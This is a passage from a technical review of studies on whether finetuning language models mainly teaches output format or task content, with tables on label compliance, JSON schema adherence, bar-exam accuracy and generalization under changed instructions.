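Training on one example per task, several hundred in total, more than tripled the exact-match score, but only to the level of the guesser. Among replies that were permitted labels, accuracy (exact match divided by format compliance) was about 47% before training (12.78/27) and 44% after it (43/97). The compliant replies before training may have come from easier tasks, so the small drop is weak evidence that the model became worse at choosing labels, but there is no sign that it became better. With 200 examples per task, exact match reached 52%, clearly above guessing.

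An average equal to the guesser's doesn't prove that the trained model was guessing, since the model could have done better than chance on some tasks and worse on others. The T0 result is easier to interpret because the model's weights stayed the same. Constrained decoding added 17 points by removing replies outside the output space. This moved T0 from below the guesser to above both the guesser and TK-Instruct, so it could already choose among the labels better than its original scores indicated.

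These experiments are from 2023. Kung and Peng studied models with at most 7 billion parameters and did not examine RLHF. They also point out that a pretrained model may already understand instructions to some degree, which their method can't detect. Their later test with a 7B Llama model suggests that content matters a little more in larger models. Training with full definitions gave 59.2% exact match, compared with 56.6% for stripped ones.

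### Training on changed labels

Shuffling the training answers, as in the mT5 experiment, is the cleanest way to isolate form, because it leaves nothing else to learn except how often each label occurs. *Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* (Agrawal and Ganapathy, 2025) describes a method called random label finetuning, which differs from shuffling because every training answer is correct for its prompt. The trained model had 13 billion parameters and accepted both speech and text. Each prompt defined the classes, and the software swapped the definitions among the class names at every training step. One prompt might define "neutral" as approval or happiness and the next as criticism or sadness, and the required answer changed to match.

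In STRIDE terms, the prompt might define "Spoofing" as exposing data to people who should not see it, which would make "Spoofing" the correct answer for the payroll threat. A model has to use the definitions in the prompt to answer correctly, because memorizing which threats go with which label won't work.

Agrawal and Ganapathy trained the model to recognize three kinds of sentiment, then tested it on a different task, recognizing 18 kinds of action in bank conversations. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. In the version with symbols, words such as "alpha" replaced the class names.

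| Training | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 12.5 |
| Sentiment, ordinary labels | 0.8 | 19.3 |
| Sentiment, symbols | 0.8 | 22.6 |
| Sentiment, swapped definitions | 3.8 | 47.0 |
| Bank conversations, ordinary labels | 38.0 | 52.5 |

Training with ordinary labels and training with swapped definitions used the same class names as answers, but with five examples the resulting scores differed by almost 28 points. Learning only the output form should have led to similar scores, so the swapped definitions seem to have taught the model to use the information in the prompt. Part of the difference could come from form, because a model with ordinary training may have kept giving sentiment labels on the bank task, and the study doesn't report how many replies used a permitted label. The advantage was much smaller in the other direction. With five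 examples, models trained on bank conversations scored 42.3 on sentiment after ordinary training and 45.8 after training with swapped definitions.

Swapping the definitions made the model worse at the original task. Without examples in the prompt, it scored 46.4 on sentiment, compared with 61.1 after ordinary finetuning. A developer who needs only one fixed set of labels would do better with ordinary finetuning.

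### Whether finetuning teaches mainly style

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest claim about form. Its superficial alignment hypothesis states that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment (later training to respond as users want) teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with them.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the idea that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that finetuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. The study finetuned a pretrained Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. People rated its responses at least as good as those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of comparisons. They also tended to prefer its responses to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. This is good evidence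 that a small dataset can produce a capable assistant. But the prompts were mostly open-ended and people judged the overall response, so the ratings reflect both style and content.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with checkable answers. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 school math problems from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. A model judge nevertheless preferred the LIMA copy's responses in 84.4% of comparisons and the GSM8K copy's in 0.24%, so preference can be a very poor measure of whether a model solves the task.

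They also counted format errors and reasoning errors separately with 0, 100 and 1,000 training examples and with the full set. The tasks were GSM8K and questions that require several facts in sequence. The training answers had a fixed form: a chain of smaller questions, a separator and a final answer. GPT-4o checked every wrong response for both kinds of error, which could occur together. Format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew.

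Raghavendra and colleagues also report that total mistakes correlated more closely with reasoning errors (r² of 0.98 and 0.99 on the two tasks) than with format errors (0.93 and 0.83). This is weak evidence because it covers only a few amounts of training data and a wrong answer usually involves a reasoning error anyway. The separate curves are better evidence, though they leave out correct answers in the wrong format. If the pattern holds for STRIDE, about a hundred labelled threats might be enough to get bare labels, while many more could still improve the choice between tampering and elevation of privilege.

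A finetuned model may make fewer reasoning errors because it learned to reason better or because it learned to use an ability it already had. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports a result that favours the second explanation. A model finetuned only on long solutions with wrong final answers averaged 63.1% across several benchmarks, just 3.2 points below one trained on correct solutions. Deleting, inserting or shuffling steps in the training solutions lowered scores far more. However, a solution with a wrong final answer can contain many correct steps, and the order of steps is part of the reasoning as well as the form.

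In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) finetuned versions of a small model saved at different points in pretraining. Finetuning helped most on tasks the model had shown no ability to do beforehand, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Sun and Dredze scored classification by comparing the probabilities of the labels' first tokens, so the model could not lose points for a descriptive answer. For those tasks to improve, finetuning must have changed how the model ranked the labels, not just taught it to leave out an explanation.

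Another approach is to limit which parts of the model can change. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, took pretrained Llama 2 models and trained only the last layer, which converts the internal representation into token scores, to imitate the chat versions. This recovered on average 58% of the chat models' gain in math and 78% of their gain in truthfulness. The pretrained and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens of a response, which are the whole reply when a task requires only a label. The new last layer removed nearly all of the difference in those tokens.

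Adjusting the last layer did not fully reproduce the chat model's behavior. In one example, the adjusted model copied the chat model's step-by-step layout but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment also involves deeper knowledge, such as the ability to reason and combine information. This conclusion depends on counting a change as superficial only if the last layer can make it. The step-by-step layout counts as superficial by that definition, but it probably helped with the math and so affected the content too.

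Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute persists because nobody had defined the hypothesis precisely. They measure how much information it takes to adapt a model. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, the complexity is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of program P : P, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T }

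The program can contain a prompt, training data or added weights, all in compressed form. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many otherwise very complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program that small seems too little to teach a model arithmetic, so most of the ability must have been there already. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much larger ones did not do substantially better. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this to answer the objection from error counts. A few examples can be enough for a high score even if the highest possible score takes far more information.

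Their results also show that later training does more than make existing ability easier to reach. The best GSM8K score they could get from the pretrained SmolLM3 was 58.4%, while the version with later training reached 82.8%. That training included GSM8K's own training problems, which may explain part of the gain. The measured program lengths are only upper limits, because a shorter program might exist. The lengths also don't show whether a program changes the output's form or its content.

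The labels in a STRIDE dataset contain very little information by this standard. A choice among six labels carries at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, so the labels of 1,000 threats carry at most 2,585 bits, or 323 bytes. A dataset this small can still raise accuracy a lot if the starting model already contains most of the information the task requires.

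## Before-and-after studies: does task finetuning remove the deviations?

Task finetuning removes most format failures, sometimes after only a few examples, but a small share can remain even after thousands. The best evidence comes from studies that tested models on held-out items of a task before and after training on it. Most of these studies report parse failures or the share of replies that fit a schema (the keys and value types a JSON object must contain), and few count descriptive answers separately.

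### The bar exam

In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on four-option questions from the Multistate Bar Examination, part of the licensing exam for US lawyers. They had 1,514 training questions from seven areas of law and 200 separate test questions. A reply had to name the area of law, choose an option and explain the choice, in JSON, Markdown or a numbered list. Some prompts included a solved example, and some asked for the explanation before the option.

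If the scoring program's main pattern found no option in a reply, the program tried other patterns, and it counted any reply it still couldn't parse as a wrong answer. The table gives percentages averaged over all versions of the prompt. The "parsed only" columns divide accuracy by the share of replies that the program could parse, a calculation that the paper doesn't make.

| Training examples per area | Llama 2: failures | Accuracy | Parsed only | Llama 3: failures | Accuracy | Parsed only |
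|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.7 | 18.5 | 32.3 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 51.5 |
| 1 | 31.0 | 21.9 | 31.7 | 12.5 | 46.1 | 52.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 31.7 | 33.5 | 1.6 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 34.1 | 35.0 | 1.6 | 52.5 | 53.4 |
| 75 | 2.4 | 35.9 | 36.8 | 0.6 | 52.0 | 52.3 |
| 125 | 2.5 | 35.5 | 36.4 | 0.7 | 50.1 | 50.5 |
| Up to 225 | 5.0 | 36.8 | 38.7 | 0.7 | 51.6 | 52.0 |

The smallest training set apparently had seven questions. The paper sometimes refers to a single training sample, but elsewhere it gives the sizes per area of law. Training on the smallest set cut Llama 3's failures by more than half. With 20 questions per area, both models failed on fewer than 3% of replies. Llama 2 failed more often again with the largest training set, reaching 35% in its worst run.

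Fernandes and colleagues mostly describe failures other than descriptive answers. Before finetuning, both models often repeated a sentence until they hit the token limit, so they never reached the option if the prompt asked for the explanation first. Llama 3 also copied text from the prompt, including the headings that the parser searched for. Finetuning on even the smallest training set stopped the endless repetition, which fits with the end-of-response token being part of the loss.

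### How much of the bar exam gain was format

With 20 examples per area, Llama 3's overall accuracy rose by 16.7 points, but its accuracy among parsed replies rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%. If accuracy among parsed replies had stayed at 51.5% while the parsed share grew from 69.5% to 98.4%, overall accuracy would still have reached 50.7%. By this estimate, about 15 of the 16.7 points came from format. Llama 2 seems to have learned more law than Llama 3. It gained 18.3 points with the largest training set, and by the same calculation about 12 of them came from format and 6 from better answers.

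The calculation is valid only if both averages cover the same runs. They appear to, because the untrained Llama 2 accuracy is identical in the paper's two tables and the Llama 3 figures differ by less than 0.2 points.

A less safe assumption is that the unparsed replies would have been right as often as the parsed ones. If Llama 3 could instead only have guessed on the questions where its reply was unparsed, with a one in four chance of being right, its underlying accuracy would be about 43.4% before training and 52.9% after it, and 9.5 points of the 16.7-point gain would come from better answers.

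Untrained models failed less often when the prompt included a solved example, so prompts with examples supplied a larger share of the parsed replies before training than after. If those prompts also led to better answers, the calculation understates what the models learned. Separating content from format exactly, as Chen and colleagues did for self-correction, would require the replies to each question from both before and after training.

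The results for the best prompts support the view that Llama 3 learned little law. Its best prompt version averaged 56.9% without finetuning and 59.0% with 20 examples per area, a difference of about four questions out of 200. With the full training set, the best version averaged 55.7%.

### Strict and tolerant scores for the same models

In *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, Strozzi (2026) scored replies both ways before and after finetuning. The 200 test tasks covered 40 skills, such as spotting a logical fallacy or a cognitive bias. Strozzi trained three Qwen3.5 models on 353 solutions written by Claude Opus 4.7, each containing reasoning and a final line that began "ANSWER:". Every training prompt included a step-by-step procedure for the skill, but the models were tested both with and without it.

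Under strict scoring, a program looked for the answer line in 167 of the tasks, and Opus graded the other 33, which asked for free-form answers. Under tolerant scoring, Opus graded all 200. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed.

| Model | Procedure in prompt | Strict, before | Tolerant, before | Strict, after | Tolerant, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | No | 62.5 | 66.5 | 63.5 | 71.0 |
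| Qwen3.5 0.8B | Yes | 51.0 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | No | 68.5 | 75.5 | 75.0 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | Yes | 71.0 | 81.5 | 82.5 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | No | 0 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Yes | 0 | 84.0 | 88.0 | 98.5 |

Missing answer lines can't fully explain the 4B model's strict score of zero. Strozzi interprets the score as a case of right answers in the wrong form, and spot checks did find correct reasoning without the required last line. But Opus graded the free-form tasks even under strict scoring. Without the procedure, Opus accepted 170 of the 200 replies under tolerant scoring. Even if all 30 rejected replies were free-form, three free-form replies would still have been accepted, so the strict score should have been at least 3 out of 200.

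The strict and tolerant scores for the untrained 4B model come from separately generated replies, so the strict run may have had another fault, such as empty or incomplete replies. The paper doesn't explain why the two scores differ. The rise from 0% to 83.5% is therefore an unreliable measure of how much finetuning improved the format.

Finetuning was less effective at removing format deviations in the smaller models. Strict scoring lowered the untrained 2B model's score by 7 points without the procedure and 10.5 with it. After finetuning, it still lowered the score by 6.5 and 9 points. For the 0.8B model, the loss grew after finetuning from 4 to 7.5 points without the procedure and from 8 to 12 with it. All the training answers ended in the same kind of line, but the finetuned models still sometimes wrote "Final Answer: X" or "I conclude X", or stated the answer in a sentence.

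The answers themselves improved, with tolerant scores rising by 4.5 to 7 points without the procedure and by 10 to 14.5 points with it. Strozzi argues that learning only the format would have raised both scores equally, so the models must also have become better at using the procedure. A second judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with Opus on at least 93% of the replies from every model. However, Opus wrote the tasks and training answers and graded the replies, and each model had only one evaluation run. The study also had no comparison model trained on 353 general responses, so any well-reasoned examples might have produced the same gain.

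Strict scoring also reversed the ranking of the finetuned 2B model and a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no training on the answer line. Under strict scoring, the 2B model scored 82.5% and Haiku scored 80.0% with the procedure. Under tolerant scoring, Haiku scored 98.5% and the 2B model 91.5%.

Finetuning also introduced a deviation. The finetuned 4B model referred to a procedure in 35 of its 200 replies to prompts that had none, because all its training prompts had contained one. About 94% of those replies were still correct.

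### JSON extraction and tool calls

Finetuning brings compliance close to 100% on many extraction tasks. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) reports before-and-after results for eight instruction-tuned models, from 270 million to 8 billion parameters, that extracted merchant details from financial transactions. Each model was tested with two prompts, giving 16 before-and-after pairs. Before finetuning, some models met the schema on 4% of records or fewer, but many of their values were right. Qwen 3.5 4B, for instance, correctly extracted 705 states and 568 cities from 1,213 records. After finetuning, every model met the schema on at least 95.6% of records with either prompt.

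Accuracy rose in all 16 pairs. The smallest gain was in the pair with the best starting score, where Qwen 3.5 4B's F1 rose from 0.758 to 0.966. Its exact-match score rose from 47.3% to 91.7%. Exact match gives no partial credit, unlike F1, so a model that already finds most of the values can still improve a lot on exact match.

A finetuned model can follow the required format and still get the content wrong. In *From Language to Action in Arabic*, Nacar, Alquffari and colleagues (2026) finetuned a 270-million-parameter model on 41,104 examples to turn Arabic requests into tool calls, which are structured commands that another program executes. On held-out requests that needed a tool, parse failures fell from 87% to below 1%. The finetuned model named the right tool in 62% to 76% of cases, depending on the dialect, compared with less than 9% before. But only 20.3% of its replies were fully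 correct in the paper's breakdown of errors, up from 0.3%.

In the same breakdown, the share of replies with a wrong tool rose from 3.3% to 23.6%, and the share with wrong arguments from 5.4% to 20.2%. Before finetuning, the program could read so few replies that most wrong choices were never counted, so these increases don't show that finetuning made the model worse at choosing tools.

Length limits still cause failures after finetuning. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) covers finetuned models that listed medical terms as JSON arrays. Automatic extraction failed completely on only 19 of 24,681 replies. But with a limit of 900 tokens, 2,233 of 11,691 replies (19%) needed repair because the array was incomplete, compared with 92 of 11,691 with larger limits.

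### How many examples a form takes

Models need few examples to learn to choose among fixed labels. In Kung and Peng's experiments, one example per task was enough for 97% of replies to be permitted labels. More complicated formats take more examples. In *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026), a model that converts text into graphs of its meaning produced invalid output for 23.9% of test inputs after training on 600 graphs. With 9,057 graphs, the rate was still 4.4%.

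The remaining failures were concentrated on certain inputs. Of the outputs sampled from the model trained on 600 graphs, 55% were invalid. If failures were independent, eight attempts at the same input would all fail with probability 0.55⁸, or about 0.8%, but all eight failed for 10.2% of inputs. With the full training set, 12% of single samples were invalid and all eight failed for 0.4% of inputs, roughly 100,000 times the rate that independence would predict. Retrying therefore helps, but much less than it would if failures were independent.

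Long replies with many required parts may need even more examples. Sathish (2026), in *Pramana*, trained models to solve logic puzzles in six labelled sections that follow a school of Indian philosophy. A 3B model trained on 20 examples and an 8B model trained on 55 each produced the full structure in only four of ten replies. Some replies lacked a section, and others used a category that was not permitted. The paper gives conflicting figures for the 8B model's accuracy. It reports that all ten answers were right, but its breakdown by puzzle type adds up to only four. If all ten were right, this would be a clear case of correct content in the wrong form, but the result needs a larger and more consistent test.

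### Training data that lowers compliance

Finetuning on JSON can make a model worse at producing the JSON that a particular task requires. In *STAGE*, Ahn, Son and Yu (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B on four datasets. Each example contained a text, a schema and the correct JSON. They then tested every copy on 851 reports from their own dataset, also called STAGE.

In STAGE, language models wrote reports around real spreadsheet tables, and a program checked that the values in the JSON appeared in the table. For the JSONSchemaBench data, Qwen3-4B itself filled in existing schemas and wrote matching texts. ScrapeGraphAI pairs web pages with answers from language models, and Glaive consists of conversations in which an assistant calls a function. The table gives the untrained model's scores in percent and each copy's change in percentage points. Value accuracy is the share of correct values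 that the model put in the right place.

| Training data | Examples | Replies that fit the schema | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 91.2% | 68.8% |
| JSONSchemaBench | 4,324 | −6.8 | −9.2 |
| ScrapeGraphAI | 20,000 | −16.2 | −19.8 |
| Glaive | 20,000 | −47.9 | −34.5 |
| STAGE | 18,560 | +7.1 | +21.9 |

JSON parse failures stayed at or below 3.1% for every copy, so a study that counted only those would have missed nearly all of the damage. The copy trained on Glaive often used the wrong keys, and about a fifth of its keys were not in the schema.

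STAGE data had an advantage because the test reports came from the same process as its training reports. The results therefore don't establish that the other datasets are worse in general, but they do show that training on 20,000 examples of a related task can leave a model performing well below its starting point. The researchers used the same training settings for all four datasets, so different settings can't explain the differences, though tuning the settings for each dataset might have reduced the drops in performance.

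Ahn and colleagues also tried constrained decoding, which they could apply to 798 of the 851 schemas. For the untrained model, it raised the share of replies that fit the schema from 92.1% to 95.2% but lowered value accuracy from 69.1% to 66.9%. Finetuning on STAGE raised both, to 98.2% and 90.7% on the full test.

On 194 real tax forms, regulatory filings and similar documents, STAGE training raised the share of Qwen3-4B's replies that fit the schema from 78.0% to 84.9%, but value accuracy fell from 39.1% to 34.5%. On long advertising invoices, the finetuned model tended to end its list of items too early. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to training reports that were short and contained few repeated records. An incomplete list can still fit the schema, so a format check wouldn't detect the missing items.

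Faults in the training examples can also prevent the model from learning the format. In early experiments by Nacar and colleagues, descriptions of all the tools made the prompts about 4,900 tokens long, but the training software kept only the first 2,048. This cut off the tool call at the end, so the examples no longer contained the answer the model was supposed to learn. The researchers fixed this by listing only five tools in each prompt. They also replaced inconsistent spellings of the same argument with one standard value.

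The prompt at test time should resemble the prompts used in training. *Chinese Essay Rhetoric Recognition Using LoRA, In-context Learning and Model Ensemble* (2026) describes a 72B Qwen model finetuned on 50 essays. Leaving solved examples out of the test prompt made it more like the training prompts and reduced JSON parsing errors. But the model also produced more labels outside the permitted set, perhaps because the examples had shown which labels existed.

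The notation a model is finetuned to produce also affects the content of its answers. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) finetuned two models with fewer than a billion parameters to turn pizza orders into structured trees. They wrote the same trees in six notations and compared 300 training runs. A notation made of ordinary words gave the best accuracy on both models. On Qwen3.5 0.8B, it reached 87.5%, compared with 85.8% for the original bracketed notation. It also reduced well-formed but wrong outputs by a factor of 2.3 on that model and 1.8 on the other. Much of the difference came from orders with negation, such as requests to leave something out. Shortening the notation alone did not help.

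### The starting model's habits

Training on suitable data can bring a weak model almost level with a stronger one in format. On the STAGE test, the share of Llama 3.2 1B's replies that fitted the schema rose from 21.6% before training to 93.4% after it, while Qwen3-4B's rose from 91.2% to 98.2%. The improvement carried over less well to DeepJSONEval, a JSON benchmark from another source, where the Llama model's format score rose from 2.3% to 38.0% and Qwen's from 91.4% to 93.4%.

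Habits from earlier training may be harder to correct than a lack of skill. In *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction*, Bissa, Vyas and Jain (2026) gave models a screenshot, a description of a user and the user's goal. The models had to write what the user was thinking, often in a few words such as "check cart". They finetuned Qwen3-VL-8B and the larger Gemma-4-26B on the same 13,796 examples, then tested both on 661 others.

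Qwen learned to write answers of about the right length. Gemma usually gave short answers too, but in 26 cases (4%) it wrote notes under headings such as "Persona" and "Draft 1" and reached the limit of 1,500 tokens without a final answer. In one of these cases, the reference answer was "check cart" (10 characters), and Gemma wrote 5,425 characters of notes. The software returned these notes as reasoning and left the answer empty, so the failures resemble unfinished reasoning more than ordinary descriptive answers.

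The unfinished replies account for little of the difference in quality. Qwen averaged 0.783 and Gemma 0.441 on a measure of similarity in meaning to the reference answers, where 1 is a perfect match. Even perfect scores on all 26 failures would have raised Gemma's average by less than 0.04. Most of its lower score came from complete answers that differed from what the users had said.

Bissa and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, that Gemma had learned to write drafts in its earlier training and that their finetuning was too weak to replace this behaviour. They did not test either model before finetuning, so it is unclear how often Gemma wrote drafts to begin with or how much the finetuning reduced them. Gemma's batches (the text processed before each weight update) were eight times as large as Qwen's, so its weights were probably updated far fewer times over the same three passes through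 the data. This could also explain why more of its old behaviour remained.

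## Tests under changed instructions: what format-trained models do outside the trained form

A model finetuned on thousands of threats with bare STRIDE labels could have learned to answer in whatever form the prompt asks for, or to write one of the six labels and stop. If every training prompt asks for a label, both rules produce the same replies and the same loss, so the data doesn't favour the first. The rules produce different replies only when the instruction changes, for example when the prompt asks for a category's number (4) instead of its name ("Information disclosure").

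### Format specialization

Wang and colleagues also tested their mT5 model, finetuned to answer "True" or "False", on other tasks. After 300 training steps, 90% of its replies to trivia questions were "True" or "False", even though each prompt included a solved example. After 500 steps, more than 99% of its replies to an English-to-German translation prompt were also "True" or "False". They call this format specialization, and they count language, length and punctuation as part of the format.

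In one example, the task was to summarize a report on Lewis Hamilton's victory in the Italian Grand Prix. The pretrained model gave a summary but named the wrong race, the British Grand Prix. The finetuned model replied "True".

Their remedy, ProMoT, is meant to keep the form out of the model's weights. In the first stage, the researchers freeze the model and train only a soft prompt, a short series of trainable vectors placed before the input. Since form is learned first and the soft prompt is too small to learn much else, it should absorb mostly the form. In the second stage, they freeze the soft prompt, leave it in place and train the model itself. The outputs already have the required form by then, so the weights change mainly in response to content. Afterwards, a developer keeps the soft prompt for the trained task and removes it for everything else.

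The table gives scores out of 100, using the usual measure for each task. Prompts for the four untrained tasks contained one solved example.

| Task | Pretrained | Ordinary finetuning | Two stages | Soft prompt and model trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false (trained) | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| CB, a similar labelling task | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 | 0.8 |
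| XSum, news summaries | 6.4 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| English to German | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

Training the soft prompt and the model at the same time did not help, so the benefit comes from the order of the stages, not the extra parameters. Ordinary finetuning lowered the mean over all eight untrained tasks by only 2.1 points, because the large gain on CB offset six scores that fell to almost zero.

The remedy is also incomplete. When the training task was translation from English to French, the two-stage model improved from 1.8 to 18.5 on translation into Romanian, but its XSum score fell from 6.4 to 1.5. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee how much of the format the soft prompt absorbs. They tested only pretrained models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

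### The same habit in other models

In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained copies of Llama 2 7B, each on 2,000 examples of a single task. The copies trained on labels scored almost zero at writing summaries and questions because they mostly replied with labels. Training on summaries or questions seemed to harm classification much less. But the researchers scored classification by the probabilities of the permitted labels, which would not detect descriptive answers, so the difference may come partly from the scoring.

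The prompt format was part of the cause. All the prompts began with the same "###" marks, which may have made every task resemble the trained one. When the prompts had no shared opening, the model trained on Amazon reviews began to write summaries again, though it still failed to write questions.

Yang and colleagues also tried putting solved examples in the training prompts. This eased the problem for copies trained on labels but generally lowered their accuracy on the trained task. In the mT5 experiments, putting one solved example before every training input did not help, and the TriviaQA score was 0.03.

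Training on several tasks does not necessarily prevent the problem. In *ALERT*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) finetuned OPT, a family of pretrained models, on ten reasoning datasets and tested it with five prompt templates. They counted how often a reply copied the wording of the solved examples, such as "the answer is ... because ...". Models finetuned on answers alone did this less often than the pretrained model. Models finetuned on answers with explanations followed the wording well, but their scores varied more across templates than the pretrained model's. By exact match, training on answers alone seemed to make the model worse, but the same finetuned models scored higher than the pretrained model when the researchers ignored capitalization, punctuation and spacing.

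A model can learn a narrow answer form even without being trained on labels. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught three instruction-tuned models new facts from biomedical articles or technical documents, using 9,600 questions with answers of about 30 tokens. Afterwards, the median reply to an IFEval instruction shrank from 190 words to 20, and IFEval accuracy fell by 45 points on average. One instruction asked for a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. The finetuned SmolLM3 3B wrote a single sentence instead of a letter and capitalized the first word: "Please go and vote in the upcoming election."

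On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the share of replies with no extractable answer rose from 6% to 45%. Accuracy on MMLU, which the researchers measured by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, fell by only 0.4 points. A developer who checked the finetuned model only by comparing option probabilities would have missed nearly all of the damage.

### Finetuning and reinforcement learning under changed rules

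Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, asked whether reinforcement learning has the same weakness. They finetuned an 11B Llama model, then trained it further with either more finetuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for both.

In the card game, the model has to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24 and return it in a JSON object. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. It learned to give turns as compass directions such as "northeast", but the test required "left", "slightly right" and similar terms. The prompt always stated the current rule. The table shows the percentage of card hands solved or navigation steps chosen correctly under the new rules.

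| Task | Shared starting point | More finetuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The navigation test is closer to a change of output format, since the route stays the same and only the permitted words for turns change. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests that the finetuned model kept using compass directions. The card results are harder to interpret because the new rule also required arithmetic with numbers above 10, which never appeared in training, so a model could read the rule correctly and still fail.

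The advantage of reinforcement learning in the card game was also small and depended on retries. A program checked each attempt and reported any errors to the model. In separate runs with the text version, reinforcement learning gained about 0.5 points with one checked attempt per hand and 6.0 points with ten.

When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the Llama model without finetuning it first, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling replies without the required structure, so the program could not extract an answer to reward. Finetuning the model first solved this by stabilising the output format. But when too much finetuning had reduced a navigation model's accuracy under the new rule to less than 1%, reinforcement learning could not restore it, and the model went on applying the old rule.

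To test whether the training data caused the drop in accuracy, the researchers finetuned another model on card games that included wrong attempts and the program's feedback. Accuracy under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that memorization is a property of finetuning itself. The experiment doesn't establish that, because the training games varied the attempts but not the rule, so the model could still learn them without using the instruction about face cards.

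However, a fixed output form can't explain all the failures. Finetuning lowered accuracy from 23.6% to 13.7% when the rule stayed the same and only the colour of the cards in the images changed.

### Training on one frozen prompt

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that the failure comes from frozen prompts, where the instructions are the same in every training example. A model can then reach a low loss by ignoring the instructions. They finetuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban models learned to reply "up", "down", "left" or "right". The test prompts gave the moves new names, such as the numbers 1 to 4.

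The researchers first measured how often a reply used one of the permitted names, whether or not the move was good. This share was high early in finetuning and then dropped rapidly. To find out what the models were doing instead, they built a deliberately inconsistent test in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring program accepted only the old words. A model that obeyed the prompt would always fail, while one that ignored it would do as well as in training.

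Qwen solved 98% of the puzzles with the training prompt, 93% in the inconsistent test, and none when both the prompt and the program required numbers. Llama solved 92%, 90% and 0%. Both models could still solve the puzzles, but they kept writing the trained words. A STRIDE model that did the same would answer "Information disclosure" when the prompt required the number 4.

Lin and colleagues then varied the training prompts. In each example, they replaced the names of the moves with four random words and stated what each word meant. Random label finetuning, described earlier for sentiment labels, uses the same idea. Lin and colleagues also tried training solutions that included reasoning before the move. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, with Qwen first and Llama second.

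| Training | Old words | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Prompt asks for numbers, program accepts words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, answer only | 98, 92 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 93, 90 |
| Varied prompts, answer only | 91, 91 | 89, 91 | 84, 85 | 0, 0 |
| Fixed prompt, with reasoning | 100, 99 | 80, 43 | 22, 21 | 3, 32 |
| Varied prompts, with reasoning | 100, 99 | 98, 95 | 100, 99 | 0, 0 |
| Brief finetuning, then reinforcement learning | 90, 43 | 69, 28 | 55, 10 | 0, 0 |

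Varying the names was enough to make both models follow new ones, though Qwen scored 7 points lower on the old ones and Llama 1 point lower. This is strong evidence that finetuning can teach more than a fixed form. Penalizing changes to the weights or token probabilities helped less than varying the prompts.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is weaker. Llama solved only 43% of the puzzles with the old words after reinforcement learning, so that run may have gone badly. The solutions with reasoning came from another model, Qwen3 8B, which the researchers had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning. Their recipe therefore still needs reinforcement learning to produce the data, though not to train the final model. They also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average over the test conditions, which probably raised all the scores somewhat.

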